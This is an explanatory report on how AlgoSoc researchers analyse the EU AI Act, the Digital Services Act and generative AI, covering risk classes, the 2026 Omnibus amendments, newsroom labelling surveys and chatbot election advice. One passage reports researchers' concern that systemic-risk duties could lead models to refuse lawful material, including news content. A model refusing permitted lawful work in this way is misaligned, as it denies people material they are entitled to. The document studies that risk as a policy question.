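# AlgoSoc researchers on the EU AI Act and the regulation of generative AI

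## The AlgoSoc consortium and the European rules it studies

AlgoSoc, short for Public Values in the Algorithmic Society, is a Dutch research consortium of five universities. It studies how automated systems affect justice, health care and the media when they make decisions or influence the decisions people make. Since 2023, its researchers and their co-authors have written a good deal about two European laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA), and how they apply to generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or video).

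In May 2022 the Dutch cabinet awarded AlgoSoc 21.3 million euros under the Gravitation programme, which funds ten-year collaborations between research groups at different universities. The research council NWO runs the programme for the Ministry of Education, Culture and Science. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Millions in funding allocated to research into the algorithmic society* (2022), seven consortia shared more than 142 million euros in that round. AlgoSoc's members are the University of Amsterdam, Utrecht University, Erasmus University Rotterdam, Tilburg University and Delft University of Technology. Natali Helberger, professor of law and digital technology in Amsterdam, directs AlgoSoc, and Claes de Vreese, professor of artificial intelligence and society at the same university, is co-director. TU Delft's *Dutch cabinet is awarding 21.3 million euros to the research project*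 (2022) lists the other four principal investigators: Seda Gürses in Delft, José van Dijck in Utrecht, Monique Buijzen in Rotterdam and Corien Prins in Tilburg.

AlgoSoc's *Public Values in the Algorithmic Society* states the central question as "How do we realize public values in the algorithmic society?" In AlgoSoc's March 2023 interview *What kind of algorithmic society do we want to strive for*, Helberger gave inclusivity, diversity, equality, human dignity and autonomy as examples of such values. Helberger added that technology companies may instead value efficiency, productivity and scalability, which are easier to build into an algorithm. The consortium studies the question in three sectors (justice, health and media), and a fourth line of research compares them. According to Tilburg University (2022), its law school is responsible for the justice research.

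In the same interview, Helberger complained that regulation focuses narrowly on the algorithm and overlooks the organisation around it. That concern helps explain why so much of the later research covers the public bodies and newsrooms that use AI, as well as the firms that build it.

AlgoSoc received its award half a year before ChatGPT was released, and it still uses the term "automated decision systems". De Vreese said in the interview that very few people had been talking about generative AI a year earlier, and that he expected the programme's 50 or more projects to study new technologies as cases when they arrived.

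The project listing *Public Values in Algorithmic Society AlgoSoc* gives a formal term of 1 October 2022 to 1 October 2032, but AlgoSoc held its kick-off on 29 November 2023. The best-known text in this body of work, Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos's essay on ChatGPT and the AI Act, appeared in February 2023, after the formal start but before the kick-off. Helberger is AlgoSoc's director, but this timing makes it hard to call the essay a product of the consortium.

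Affiliations also overlap. The Institute for Information Law (IViR) in Amsterdam lists AlgoSoc as one of its projects in *Public Values in the Algorithmic Society (AlgoSoc)*, and Helberger and de Vreese had already worked together in the AI, Media and Democracy Lab. A researcher may list the institute as their affiliation on one article and the lab on the next. The six principal investigators are certain members, as are the researchers named in the project listing, such as Ernesto de León and Fabio Votta. A byline on AlgoSoc's website is weaker evidence of membership, since a consortium can publish work by guests. Diakopoulos and others who share a paper with a member count as collaborators unless AlgoSoc or one of its universities names them as part of the programme.

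### How the AI Act sorts AI systems

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It imposes stricter duties on riskier systems, and the European Commission's *AI Act* distinguishes four levels of risk. At the highest level, the law bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk systems are the next level and carry the heaviest duties short of a ban. For limited-risk systems, the main duty is to disclose that they are AI. The many remaining systems are minimal-risk and face almost no duties.

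A system can be high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers systems that are products regulated by the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or safety components of such products. Article 6(2) covers systems with a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education, law enforcement, migration, access to essential services or the administration of justice. Lawyers often call the Annex III systems "stand-alone" because they are not part of a regulated product.

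Whether a system is high-risk under Annex III depends mostly on its *intended purpose*, which is the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions and advertising. Suppose a company sells a Dutch city software that ranks job applications. The company is the provider because it develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. The city is the deployer because it uses the system professionally and under its own authority. Annex III covers recruitment, so the company must manage risks, check its data, write technical documentation and assess whether the system complies with the law before selling it. The city must follow the instructions and arrange human oversight.

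Now suppose the city pastes the same applications into a general chatbot whose maker never offered it for recruitment. Under Article 25 of the Act, whoever changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties, so these would fall to the city. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, specifies that the original maker must then give the new provider documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. The maker is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of use may be enough. The 2023 essay is about how well a law designed this way can deal with ChatGPT.

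Under Article 6(3), a provider can also keep a system that falls under Annex III out of the high-risk class by concluding that it poses no significant risk of harm. The provider must document that assessment and register the system in an EU database. The Commission wanted to abolish this registration, but the final Omnibus kept it, with a shorter form.

### General-purpose models, transparency and rights assessments

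During the negotiations, legislators added a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. The duties in this chapter apply to the model however it is later used. Every provider must supply documentation to the authorities and to companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly the large-scale harms that come with the models' capabilities. The Act as adopted in 2024 presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computation.

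These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Its AI Office can now demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require measures against risks, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover and have a model withdrawn. The office still prefers "technical compliance dialogues" with the companies and keeps its formal powers for when these fail, as the European Commission explains in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Providers that marketed a model before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

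The Omnibus also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of systems that come from the same company or corporate group as their underlying model, such as ChatGPT. Exceptions include systems for the administration of justice, one of AlgoSoc's three sectors. Outside organisations that deploy a system supervised by the AI Office stay under national supervision, so two authorities may examine the same chatbot, one overseeing its supplier and the other its deployer.

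Article 50 contains the transparency duties, and it divides them between providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains them as follows:

- Providers must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.
- Providers of generative AI must mark its output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect it. Source code and very short strings of text are exempt.
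- Deployers of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation must tell the people exposed to it.
- Deployers must visibly label deepfakes, and also AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

The duty to label text has an exception that matters greatly to newsrooms. Text needs no label if a person or organisation bears editorial responsibility for publishing it and either someone has reviewed its substance or an editor has exercised real control over it. A spell-check does not count as review. Private individuals who make a deepfake for their own amusement are not deployers, so the Act does not cover them.

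Article 27 covers a different kind of transparency, between a deployer and its supervisor. Certain deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before first using a high-risk system from Annex III. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. *Recital 96* on the European Commission's site lists education, health care, social services, housing and justice as examples of public services that private bodies may provide.

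*Article 27*, on the European Commission's site, lists the assessment's six parts. The deployer describes the process in which it will use the system, and how long and how often it will use it. It identifies the groups of people the system is likely to affect and the specific harms they could suffer. It also explains how humans will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain. The deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the results and update the assessment when circumstances change. Our city would have to identify the groups of applicants at risk, such as older candidates or people with foreign diplomas, before the software ranked anybody.

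The Omnibus did not change this core, but it reduced the paperwork. Many deployers already have to write a data protection impact assessment under the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. They may now refer to that assessment in the FRIA or copy the relevant parts into it. The AI Office must make a questionnaire template that allows for this.

### Systemic risk under the Digital Services Act

The DSA regulates online intermediaries, and its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these companies to assess the systemic risks arising from the design, functioning or use of their services, at least once a year and before introducing functions likely to have a critical impact. The risks fall into four groups: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to public debate, elections and public security;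 and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's well-being. Article 35 requires measures to reduce the risks, and Article 37 requires an independent audit. The DSA therefore ties "systemic risk" to services with huge audiences, while the AI Act ties it to highly capable models. Both laws apply when a large platform builds in a chatbot. For that case, the European Parliament and Council made the DSA's assessments and audits the "first point of entry", while the AI Office keeps its power to investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

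### What applies now

The high-risk duties for Annex III were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. By late 2025, the technical standards that companies were to follow were not ready, and many member states had not set up their supervisory authorities. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026), the Commission originally proposed in November 2025 that the duties begin some months after it confirmed that the standards were available, and no later than fixed final dates. Parliament and Council removed the condition about standards and kept the final dates. The Commission had estimated that the later start would save businesses between 68 and 204 million euros, but it made no separate impact assessment of the proposal. The consumer organisation BEUC was among those who objected to the delay.

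The amending law is European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The amended Act and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* agree on these dates:

| Date | What applies from then on | What the Omnibus changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy, the first eight bans | Softer literacy duty, same date |
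| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models | Nothing |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the general-purpose model duties; Article 50 | Only the marking delay in the next row |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking for generative systems marketed before 2 August 2026; ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material | Four extra months for marking; the ban is new |
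| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems (Annex III), including the FRIA of Article 27 | Postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | Postponed from 2 August 2027 |

The delay for marking applied only to systems already on the market, so a generator that first went on sale on or after 2 August 2026 had to mark its output from the start. The Omnibus sets no separate date for Article 27. That article is postponed because it is in Section 3 of Chapter III, which the European Parliament and Council postponed together with Sections 1 and 2.

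High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin in December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly. If one unit is sold in time, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. For systems that public authorities are to use, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. A city that buys its ranking software in 2027 could therefore use it for almost three years before the high-risk duties apply. It is not obvious whether the city would then have to carry out a FRIA, because Article 27 ties that duty to the first use of a system.

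## The legal argument: does generative AI fit a law based on intended use?

Legislators were still negotiating the AI Act when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023) argued that the draft could not deal with such a system because it assigned duties according to the use a provider intended. The journal *Internet Policy Review* published their essay on 16 February 2023.

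### Three problems with the draft

Helberger and Diakopoulos named two differences between generative AI and the systems the Act was first written for. Generative AI has no fixed context of use, since the same chatbot can write a poem, grade a school essay or judge a CV. It also spreads on an unprecedented scale, because anyone with ordinary communication skills can use it. ChatGPT had 100 million active users within months, and it was trained on 300 billion words, including personal data, policy documents, news and literature.

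Generative AI is hard to classify as high-risk or not because it has no fixed context of use. The draft Act looked at the purpose the provider intended, but the deployer chooses the purpose of a general chatbot. If the high-risk duties begin only when somebody uses the chatbot in a high-risk area, any bias, privacy violation or unlawful use of content in the training data has already passed into every application built on it. The law could instead treat every generative system as high-risk, since nobody can rule out such a use, but Helberger and Diakopoulos conceded that this would risk over-regulation. They therefore proposed a "general-risk" category with its own duties, much as the draft already treated chatbots and deepfakes separately.

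Those duties would have to deal with what they called *extraction fairness*, which is about whether companies may exploit training data on a large scale without its creators' knowledge or permission, and without crediting or paying them. The draft's data rules were about completeness, accuracy and bias, so a company could train a model on accurate and well-balanced news articles, satisfy those rules, and still treat the journalists unfairly. Extraction fairness is wider than copyright because it covers moral concerns as well as legal ones.

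The scale of use makes the risks hard to predict. Parliament had reportedly just proposed to class AI-generated text as high-risk if readers could mistake it for human writing, so its main concern was authenticity. Helberger and Diakopoulos pointed to other risks, including factual mistakes, overreliance on ChatGPT's legal expertise, disinformation that is cheap to produce, and regulators overwhelmed by the number of cases. Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, is difficult to change, so they preferred a duty that could adapt. They suggested requiring providers of very large generative models to look for systemic risks regularly, much as Article 34 of the DSA already required of the largest platforms.

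Their last concern was private ordering, meaning rules that companies set by contract. OpenAI had drawn up its own "greater risk" categories, including therapy, coaching, finance and news, and some of these were not on the Act's high-risk list. The provider of the image generator Stable Diffusion banned uses such as defamation and medical advice. Helberger and Diakopoulos thought such terms useful, but a company has reason to use them to shift liability onto the weaker party, and the draft Act set no standard for their fairness. They proposed that regulators examine the contract terms and the instructions for use. Open Future's *Helberger and Diakopoulos on the AI Act and ChatGPT* (2023) was more favourable to private ordering and suggested that regulation could work alongside RAIL licences, which restrict how a model may be used.

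### A chatbot that ranks job applicants

In the earlier example, a city pastes job applications into a general chatbot and asks for a ranking. Under the February 2023 draft, the chatbot's provider could opt out of the high-risk rules by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions. Helberger and Diakopoulos found it "entirely unclear" what the city would then have to do.

If the provider had not opted out, who carried the high-risk duties depended on how one read a phrase in the draft's Article 4b about general-purpose systems that "may be used" as high-risk ones. On a broad reading, the provider had those duties from the start, while on a narrow one nobody had them until the city began to rank people. Helberger and Diakopoulos concluded that providers' incentives to think about safety from the outset were "potentially close to zero".

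The adopted Act is clearer. The company that provides the underlying model has the duties for general-purpose models, which include having a policy for complying with copyright law, and it cannot remove them through its terms of use. Because the city has changed the chatbot's purpose, the city takes over the duties of a high-risk provider from December 2027. It is still the deployer, so it must also arrange human oversight and carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

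The opt-out still partly works, because a maker that clearly forbids high-risk uses does not have to give the city extra documentation or technical access. The city is then responsible for a system it can hardly examine, since it did not build the model and cannot see the training data. A careful city would conclude that it should not use a general chatbot for hiring. But an official who pastes CVs into one may not know that doing so makes the city a provider.

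### What the legislators adopted

Parliament adopted its amendments, which added duties for generative models, on 14 June 2023. *Can Europe's Laws Keep Up with AI's New Arms Race?* (Lennett, 2023) quoted the essay's point about context and scale and then described the amendments. This is not evidence that the essay caused them. Legislators were already drafting provisions on general-purpose AI when the essay appeared, and Open Future noted that Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Theresa List had made a similar argument for borrowing from the DSA. The table compares the essay's proposals with the final law and lists extraction fairness separately.

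| Proposal of February 2023 | The adopted Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A general-risk category with its own duties | A separate chapter on general-purpose models, which applies whatever the later use | Met |
| Attention to extraction fairness within that category | A copyright policy and a public summary of training content; no duty to pay or credit creators | Partly met |
| Regular monitoring of systemic risks, as under the DSA | Assessment and reduction of systemic risks, for the most advanced models only | Partly met |
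| Regulatory scrutiny of contract terms and instructions | Duties to pass on information; no general check on whether terms are fair | Not met |

Providers of models in the new category have few duties. In *Relevance of the AI Act and the Council of Europe Convention*, an expert opinion for the Swiss Federal Media Commission, Helberger (2024) pointed out that the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model does not have to test it for risks or reduce them. Parliament had wanted providers to design their models with safeguards against unlawful output, but the final text left this out.

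Monitoring could be marked "met" or "partly met", since Helberger and Diakopoulos asked for it only from providers of very large models. It gets the lower mark because of how the law selects those models, which is mainly by a computing threshold, though the Commission can also designate others. Helberger and Diakopoulos were worried about how many people use a system and for how many purposes. Training computation measures neither, whereas the DSA uses a threshold based on user numbers.

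Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) write in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that the computation threshold can misclassify models. A model trained with enormous computation falls into the top tier even if it has little role in society, while the law may miss a smaller model that is deeply integrated into critical infrastructure. They add that reinforcement learning and more efficient training were already undermining the threshold before the rules applied.

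Providers can show how they meet their duties by committing to a Code of Practice, which sets standards for matters such as assessing systemic risks. *LLMs as media technology* (Bouché, Helberger and colleagues, 2025) reports that the companies help draft it, together with national authorities, scientists and civil society. (LLMs are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT.) Drafting the code this way makes it more flexible than Annex III, which is what the essay called for. It also gives the companies a say in the standards that regulators will apply to them.

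### Over-regulation and the meaning of systemic risk

The legislators avoided the over-regulation that the essay warned of, since most model providers only have to produce documents and a copyright policy. Some want even lighter rules. Bouché and colleagues describe how the Commission shifted its attention to competitiveness after Mario Draghi's September 2024 report, in which he blamed a lack of competitive dynamism for holding back European innovation.

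Helberger replied that light regulation may hurt the firms it is meant to help. A newsroom that buys a model outside the systemic-risk tier cannot infer from the model's compliance with the Act that its maker used lawful data or tested for harm. The newsroom can infer more about the few models in that tier, and so may prefer them. Rules that legislators kept light to help "European champions" would then favour the biggest models. This prediction is plausible, but the opinion offers no evidence that customers choose this way.

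A harder objection is that "systemic risk" is vague. The DSA lists systemic risks without defining the term. The AI Act defines it as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, and it measures those capabilities against the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues object that large-scale discrimination, manipulation and hallucination (false output that looks reliable) can come from many kinds of model. If one leading model is biased, the bias can spread through hiring, lending and content moderation at once, so a city, a bank and a supermarket could all reject the same applicant for the same bad reason.

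Research on systemic risk in finance focuses much more on how one failure sets off others than on the properties of a single bank. Hacker and colleagues want digital regulation to follow that approach. They would consider how large and widespread the damage is, whether the collective harm exceeds the sum of individual harms, whether it is irreversible, and whether connections between systems let it cascade. They judge that the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act, which lends some support to the essay's choice of model.

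Helberger's view has become more critical. In 2025 she, Gionata Bouché, Maarten de Rijke and Max van Drunen called the transfer of systemic-risk rules from the DSA to the AI Act "even more problematic" than the original. The Act's systemic risks include false content and harm to democratic processes, and people disagree politically about what counts as either. A provider that has to reduce these risks may make its model refuse lawful material, including material a newspaper wants to publish. Bouché and colleagues warn that this could lead to "unaccountable and systemic censorship of lawful speech".

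This is only a partial reversal, because much of their complaint is that the legislators copied the DSA's monitoring duty without its protections. The DSA requires platforms to choose reasonable and proportionate measures. The AI Act's chapter on models mentions no fundamental rights safeguards that providers must observe when they reduce risks, and it gives newsrooms and readers no quick way to contest a restriction. The Commission's AI Office is the only supervisor, advised by a scientific panel. But Bouché and colleagues also note that critics consider the DSA's own version open to political misuse, which is a problem for the 2023 proposal too. They were writing before the duty took effect, so they had not observed the censorship they feared.

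Hacker and colleagues would extend the concept to large-scale hallucinations, whereas Bouché and colleagues fear the consequences of letting an authority and a few companies decide which false statements endanger society. Clearer criteria would narrow that discretion, but someone would still have to apply them to speech.

### Gaps in the adopted Act

The Swiss opinion of September 2024 is the fullest account of what Helberger thought the final Act still lacked. It is about the media, but several of the gaps it describes concern every sector.

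One is what Helberger calls a "substantive vacuum". The Act requires companies to assess risks to fundamental rights but doesn't specify when a right is at risk or how to judge whether a countermeasure works. Courts and specialised agencies have traditionally settled such questions by weighing rights against each other in context. Under the Act, providers make the first judgement, with help from technical standards. The bodies that write those standards have little expertise in fundamental rights, and critics have long complained that industry dominates them.

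The risk-based approach has its own limits. It concentrates on the AI system and pays little attention to problems in the organisation using it, such as a newsroom's lack of guidelines or an editor's lack of time to check the output. Because it aims to reduce harm, it also gives nobody a reason to build, say, a news recommender that exposes readers to more varied views. Helberger found the Council of Europe's AI convention stronger on this point, because human rights law can oblige states to create good conditions for rights as well as to prevent violations. However, the convention is vague and depends heavily on how each state applies it. National legislators in the EU can do little to fill the gaps, because the AI Act largely bars them from adopting stricter rules on matters it covers.

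The Act places most duties on providers and hardly reaches other companies in the AI value chain, such as dataset suppliers, app stores and model marketplaces. Terms of use set many of the actual rules between provider and deployer, as the essay had predicted. Helberger gives the example of clauses that let a provider change or end a service without warning, which is serious for a newspaper that has built its website around that service. Other clauses forbid reverse engineering or scraping a model, which obstructs journalists who want to investigate it. Researchers have a similar problem because the Act, unlike the DSA, gives them no right of access to data.

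Helberger's broadest criticism is about structural dependence. A few technology companies control the tools and infrastructure that the media need, and outlets with money to invest are moving ahead of those without. This can happen without violating any individual reader's rights, so a law built around risks to individual rights is poorly suited to preventing it. The EU's competition rules may address some of the problem.

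### From extraction fairness to dependence

The adopted Act partly addresses two of the four parts of the 2023 definition of extraction fairness, knowledge and authorisation. The public summary of training content gives creators some knowledge of what a company used. EU copyright law lets companies mine publicly available material unless the rightholder opts out, which is weaker than requiring them to ask first, and the Act requires model providers to have a policy for respecting those opt-outs. The Act's duties for general-purpose models do not require acknowledgement or compensation, though a publisher that has opted out can demand a licence fee.

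Helberger noted that large publishers were suing AI companies or striking deals with them, often on secret terms, while smaller ones could do neither. The Act does nothing to enable or encourage a collective solution. Existing rights have not forced companies to negotiate either. Wolters Kluwer's *The Media Pluralism Paradox* recounts how Google avoided the EU's press publishers' right in France by making previews of articles opt-in. Only measures under competition law got Google to negotiate.

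Bouché and colleagues look for a firmer basis in human rights law. They propose that lawyers treat LLMs as media technology, like the printing press or television, and not only as risky products. The European Court of Human Rights has held that freedom of expression protects the means of communication as well as the message, in a line of cases that began with equipment for receiving foreign broadcasts. If this protection extends to LLMs, a state needs a good justification for restricting a newsroom's use of them. The press must use them responsibly, and the state must protect a varied media landscape. Bouché and colleagues are arguing by analogy, since the cases concern broadcasting and the internet, and they cite no judgment on LLMs. They also accept that the court has not so far required states to pay for alternative infrastructure.

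On this view, a licensing deal can be fair to a publisher and still do harm. Some publishers let an AI company train on their archives in exchange for money and access to its models. Bouché and colleagues warn that such partnerships may deepen the publishers' dependence and leave smaller outlets further behind.

van Drunen (2025), in *Safeguarding media freedom from infrastructural reliance on AI companies*, explains how that dependence works. The obvious fear is that a company will use its power to suppress critical reporting, but van Drunen found little literature alleging that companies use their AI tools in this way. The larger problem arises even if the company has no interest in the news. A research tool that searches documents for possible stories will highlight some and miss others, and it may work badly in a small language. Somebody outside the newsroom has made those choices, and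 the editors may be unable to see or alter them.

Three conditions keep newsrooms in this position: they cannot see how the tools work, they find it costly to switch cloud provider, and they lack the resources to build their own. EU law addresses each only in part:

- The AI Act mostly yields general information about a model, which says little about its effect on a particular newspaper's values.
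- The Digital Markets Act applies to services with at least 45 million monthly end users, a test that suits social networks better than cloud services whose customers are businesses.
- The Data Act makes it easier to change cloud provider, but there is little research on whether it helps the media.
- EU funding for media innovation favours access to data and audience engagement, while newsrooms also lack money and technical staff.

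Van Drunen suggests a ban on discrimination, modelled on German media law, to stop a cloud company from raising prices for one newspaper in retaliation for its reporting. The ban would not help if the company raised prices for every newspaper, so he also points to collective bargaining and to systems compatible enough for customers to switch providers. The evidence on lock-in is mixed, however, and some media organisations report no significant difficulty. Van Drunen also observes that the AI Act may strengthen the companies' position, because a provider that must reduce risks and write instructions has more reason to dictate how newsrooms use its system.

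By 2026, much of the discussion was about bargaining power. In *Strengthening Public Interest Media in the Age of GenAI*, Colom, Poblet and Verhulst describe a vicious cycle in which AI companies train on journalism, their summaries draw readers away, publishers lose income and produce less, and less reliable material is left to train models on. Colom and Poblet also worked on a literature review for the Data Tank, which brought European media organisations together to discuss how smaller outlets could bargain with AI companies. Helberger is listed as a speaker at the Data Tank's follow-up panel, *Strengthening Media's Bargaining Power over Generative AI*.

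Helberger and van Drunen co-wrote a publication on which the Forum on Information and Democracy worked with the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (Schiffrin, Kostic and colleagues, 2025). A later report by the Forum (2026) goes further than licensing and argues that support for the media may justify levies, subsidies, and duties on AI interfaces to display or link to news. It also asks lawmakers to clarify the legal status of training data and what counts as valid consent. Together these measures would cover the parts of extraction fairness that the AI Act leaves out. The Forum's *How AI is harming public interest media's sustainability* points out that private deals favour large outlets. With a levy, legislators could direct some of the proceeds to small and local ones.

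According to IO+'s *Media vs Big Tech*, a European Parliament resolution of March 2026 rejected a one-time buyout and called for compensation for both past and future use. Such resolutions do not bind the Commission or the member states.

Payment alone would not give newsrooms control over their tools. *Generative AI and Democracy*, a study for the Council of Europe by Helberger, de Vreese and colleagues (2026), describes generative AI as a process that extracts and redistributes human and natural resources "and ultimately, power". These resources include data labellers' work and the energy and water that data centres consume, so extraction means much more than copying texts. The researchers therefore want the Council of Europe to help states map their dependence on technology companies, consider democratic values when they buy AI, and favour open datasets and interoperable systems over scale.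 The Council of Europe is separate from the EU, so it cannot write any of this into the AI Act.

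## Surveys and scenario studies: labels, news and elections

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required publishers to label AI-generated text on matters of public interest. Text is exempt if someone has reviewed it and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it, which affects how many news articles need a label.

### How far the newsroom exemption reaches

In *AI-generated journalism* (2024), Piasecki, Morosoli, Helberger and Laurens Naudts, who worked at the AI, Media and Democracy Lab, argued that a news article should carry a label if a chatbot wrote it and an editor checked it but published the text unchanged. An example is a regional newspaper's report on a council meeting, written by a chatbot, for which an editor checks only the names and figures against the minutes.

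They pointed out that publishers control nearly everything they publish, so a broad reading of "editorial control" would exempt almost all of it from the duty. In their view, the exemption should cover only text that a journalist has substantially transformed, and neither fact-checking nor paraphrasing is enough. They saw no need for a label when a journalist uses AI only for research.

The Commission has since taken a more lenient position. Someone must review the text's substance but does not have to rewrite anything, so the council report would probably need no label.

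Piasecki and colleagues had other doubts about the wording. They preferred to label all AI-generated news because it is hard to say in advance which topics are "matters of public interest". They also asked whether someone who reads a chatbot's unaltered answer on a newspaper's website is interacting "directly" with the chatbot. If so, the provider's duty to inform people would extend to that reader, and the newspaper should leave any watermark in place.

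### What Dutch readers said about labels

Their article also reports a survey of 1,448 people, whom the polling company Bilendi recruited to match the Dutch population by age, gender and education; 227 of them took part in an additional experiment. The article does not date the fieldwork. Each person saw one invented headline, about either a private donation to the national museum or a rise in immigration. A label attributed the news article to a human journalist or to AI. Participants then rated statements from 1 to 7, and the researchers counted a rating of 5 or more as agreement.

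Of these participants, 60.3% agreed that they would feel manipulated if they were not told that AI had written the news they read, and 21.5% disagreed. With a little over 200 answers, the true share who agree could be several points higher or lower, but it is very likely a majority. Piasecki and colleagues inferred an "unmistakable desire" to be informed. That is a reasonable inference, though participants were asked about feeling manipulated and not whether they wanted a label. When asked about additional information on how news is produced and distributed, 29.9% wanted it and 45.4% did not.

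The researchers also concluded that the editorial exemption goes against readers' interests, but the survey gives less support for this. The statement described news written by AI "instead of a human journalist" and did not mention an editor. Someone who objects to a newspaper replacing its reporters might not mind an AI draft that an editor has checked. Researchers would have to ask about both cases to find out.

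The labels had little measurable effect. Participants were about equally willing to share the article, pay for it or report it as misleading, whether the label named AI or a journalist. The only significant difference in behaviour was between topics, with people more inclined to talk to friends and family about immigration than about the museum. However, an appendix reports that for the immigration headline, participants trusted the source and the information less when the label named AI. The statistical tests compare four groups of roughly 50 people, so they could easily miss a small effect. Piasecki and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, who found that people were less willing to share headlines labelled as AI-generated because they thought them less accurate.

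Piasecki and colleagues recommended tools that let readers act on the information, by filtering out AI-written news, reporting an article, flagging bias or complaining to the publisher. A label could also explain where in the production process the newsroom used AI, and whose system it was. The survey evidence for these tools is weaker than the article suggests. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated being able to filter by source at 3.85 on average. The researchers call this moderately high agreement because they take 3 as the midpoint, but the midpoint is 4, so the average rating was close to neutral. Still, 38.1% wanted to be able to complain, which may be enough to justify offering the option.

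Stated preferences cannot show how a label affects people browsing a real news site. People may ask for labels and then overlook them, or distrust an accurate article because it has one. Piasecki and colleagues suggested building a realistic news website and tracking what readers do there. In September 2026, Helberger was still asking whether transparency can create more distrust, in an AlgoSoc piece called *The Label Paradox*.

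AlgoSoc's *The EU AI Act and its Implications for the Media Sector* (2024) summarises a panel on the Act that AlgoSoc and the lab held that year. Agnes Stenbom, who spoke from an industry perspective, warned that very detailed rules on what newsrooms tell their audience could come too close to regulating journalism. She welcomed transparency duties for the developers of AI models and wanted media companies to work out good practice together, without waiting for legislators. She also asked whether labels were a good idea.

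Her objection applies more to the researchers' proposals than to Article 50 as adopted. The exemption already lets editors decide what to disclose about text they have reviewed, while a legal duty to provide filters or describe each use of AI would interfere with how a newspaper presents its work. Publishers can adopt the same measures voluntarily without this problem. Piasecki and colleagues urged publishers to disclose AI use even where the Act exempts them, because readers who find out later may feel deceived.

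### AI in election campaigns

Late in the negotiations, legislators added elections to the Act's list of high-risk uses. Point 8(b) of Annex III covers AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. It exempts systems whose output people are not directly exposed to, such as tools for campaign administration or logistics. It therefore covers software that a party buys to write personalised appeals to voters, but not software that plans its volunteers' routes. A tool that selects which voters receive which appeal is harder to classify, because its output is the selection, which voters do not see, even though they see the resulting message.

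In *Caught between grand ambitions and small print*, published during the European Parliament elections of June 2024, Helberger and de Vreese (2024) saw some promise in the new entry. They thought continuous risk management could deal with deepfakes and campaigns that discourage people from voting, and that rules on data quality could keep bot-generated propaganda out of the training data.

Helberger and de Vreese nevertheless expected the entry to have a limited effect on the companies behind generative AI, because it depends on what a system is *intended* to do. OpenAI's terms excluded the use of ChatGPT for campaigning. A party that used it anyway would be in the same position as the city that ranks job applicants with a chatbot. It would take over most of the high-risk duties, including responsibility for training data that it could neither see nor change, and it could not demand OpenAI's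 help. They accepted that a party should monitor the risks of its own campaign, but found the rest of this arrangement unfair and thought it could widen the gap between richer and poorer parties. They did not discuss the exception for back-office tools, which narrows the entry further.

### Asking a chatbot how to vote

The Act does even less when a voter asks a chatbot for advice. A private individual is not a deployer and takes over no duties, and the maker of a general chatbot can say that it never intended to influence votes. Point 8(b) therefore probably imposes no duties on anyone in this situation. Providers of the most advanced models must still assess systemic risks, including foreseeable harm to democratic processes.

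Ernesto de León, Fabio Votta, Theo Araujo and de Vreese published a survey the day before the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October 2025. AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI for election advice* (2025) covers 1,220 people from the LISS panel, a standing survey panel run by the research institute Centerdata. Ten per cent said they were likely to ask ChatGPT or a similar tool for advice on candidates, parties or election issues, 13% said they might, and 77% thought it unlikely. Among people aged 18 to 34, 17.2% were likely to ask, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over.

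The researchers extrapolated this to roughly 1.8 million citizens, which is a tenth of the whole Dutch population, including children. A tenth of the roughly 13 million eligible voters would be about 1.3 million. The question was also broader than the headline, since someone who wants a chatbot to explain a party's housing policy could have answered "likely". But the researchers noted that people often underreport behaviour they think others disapprove of.

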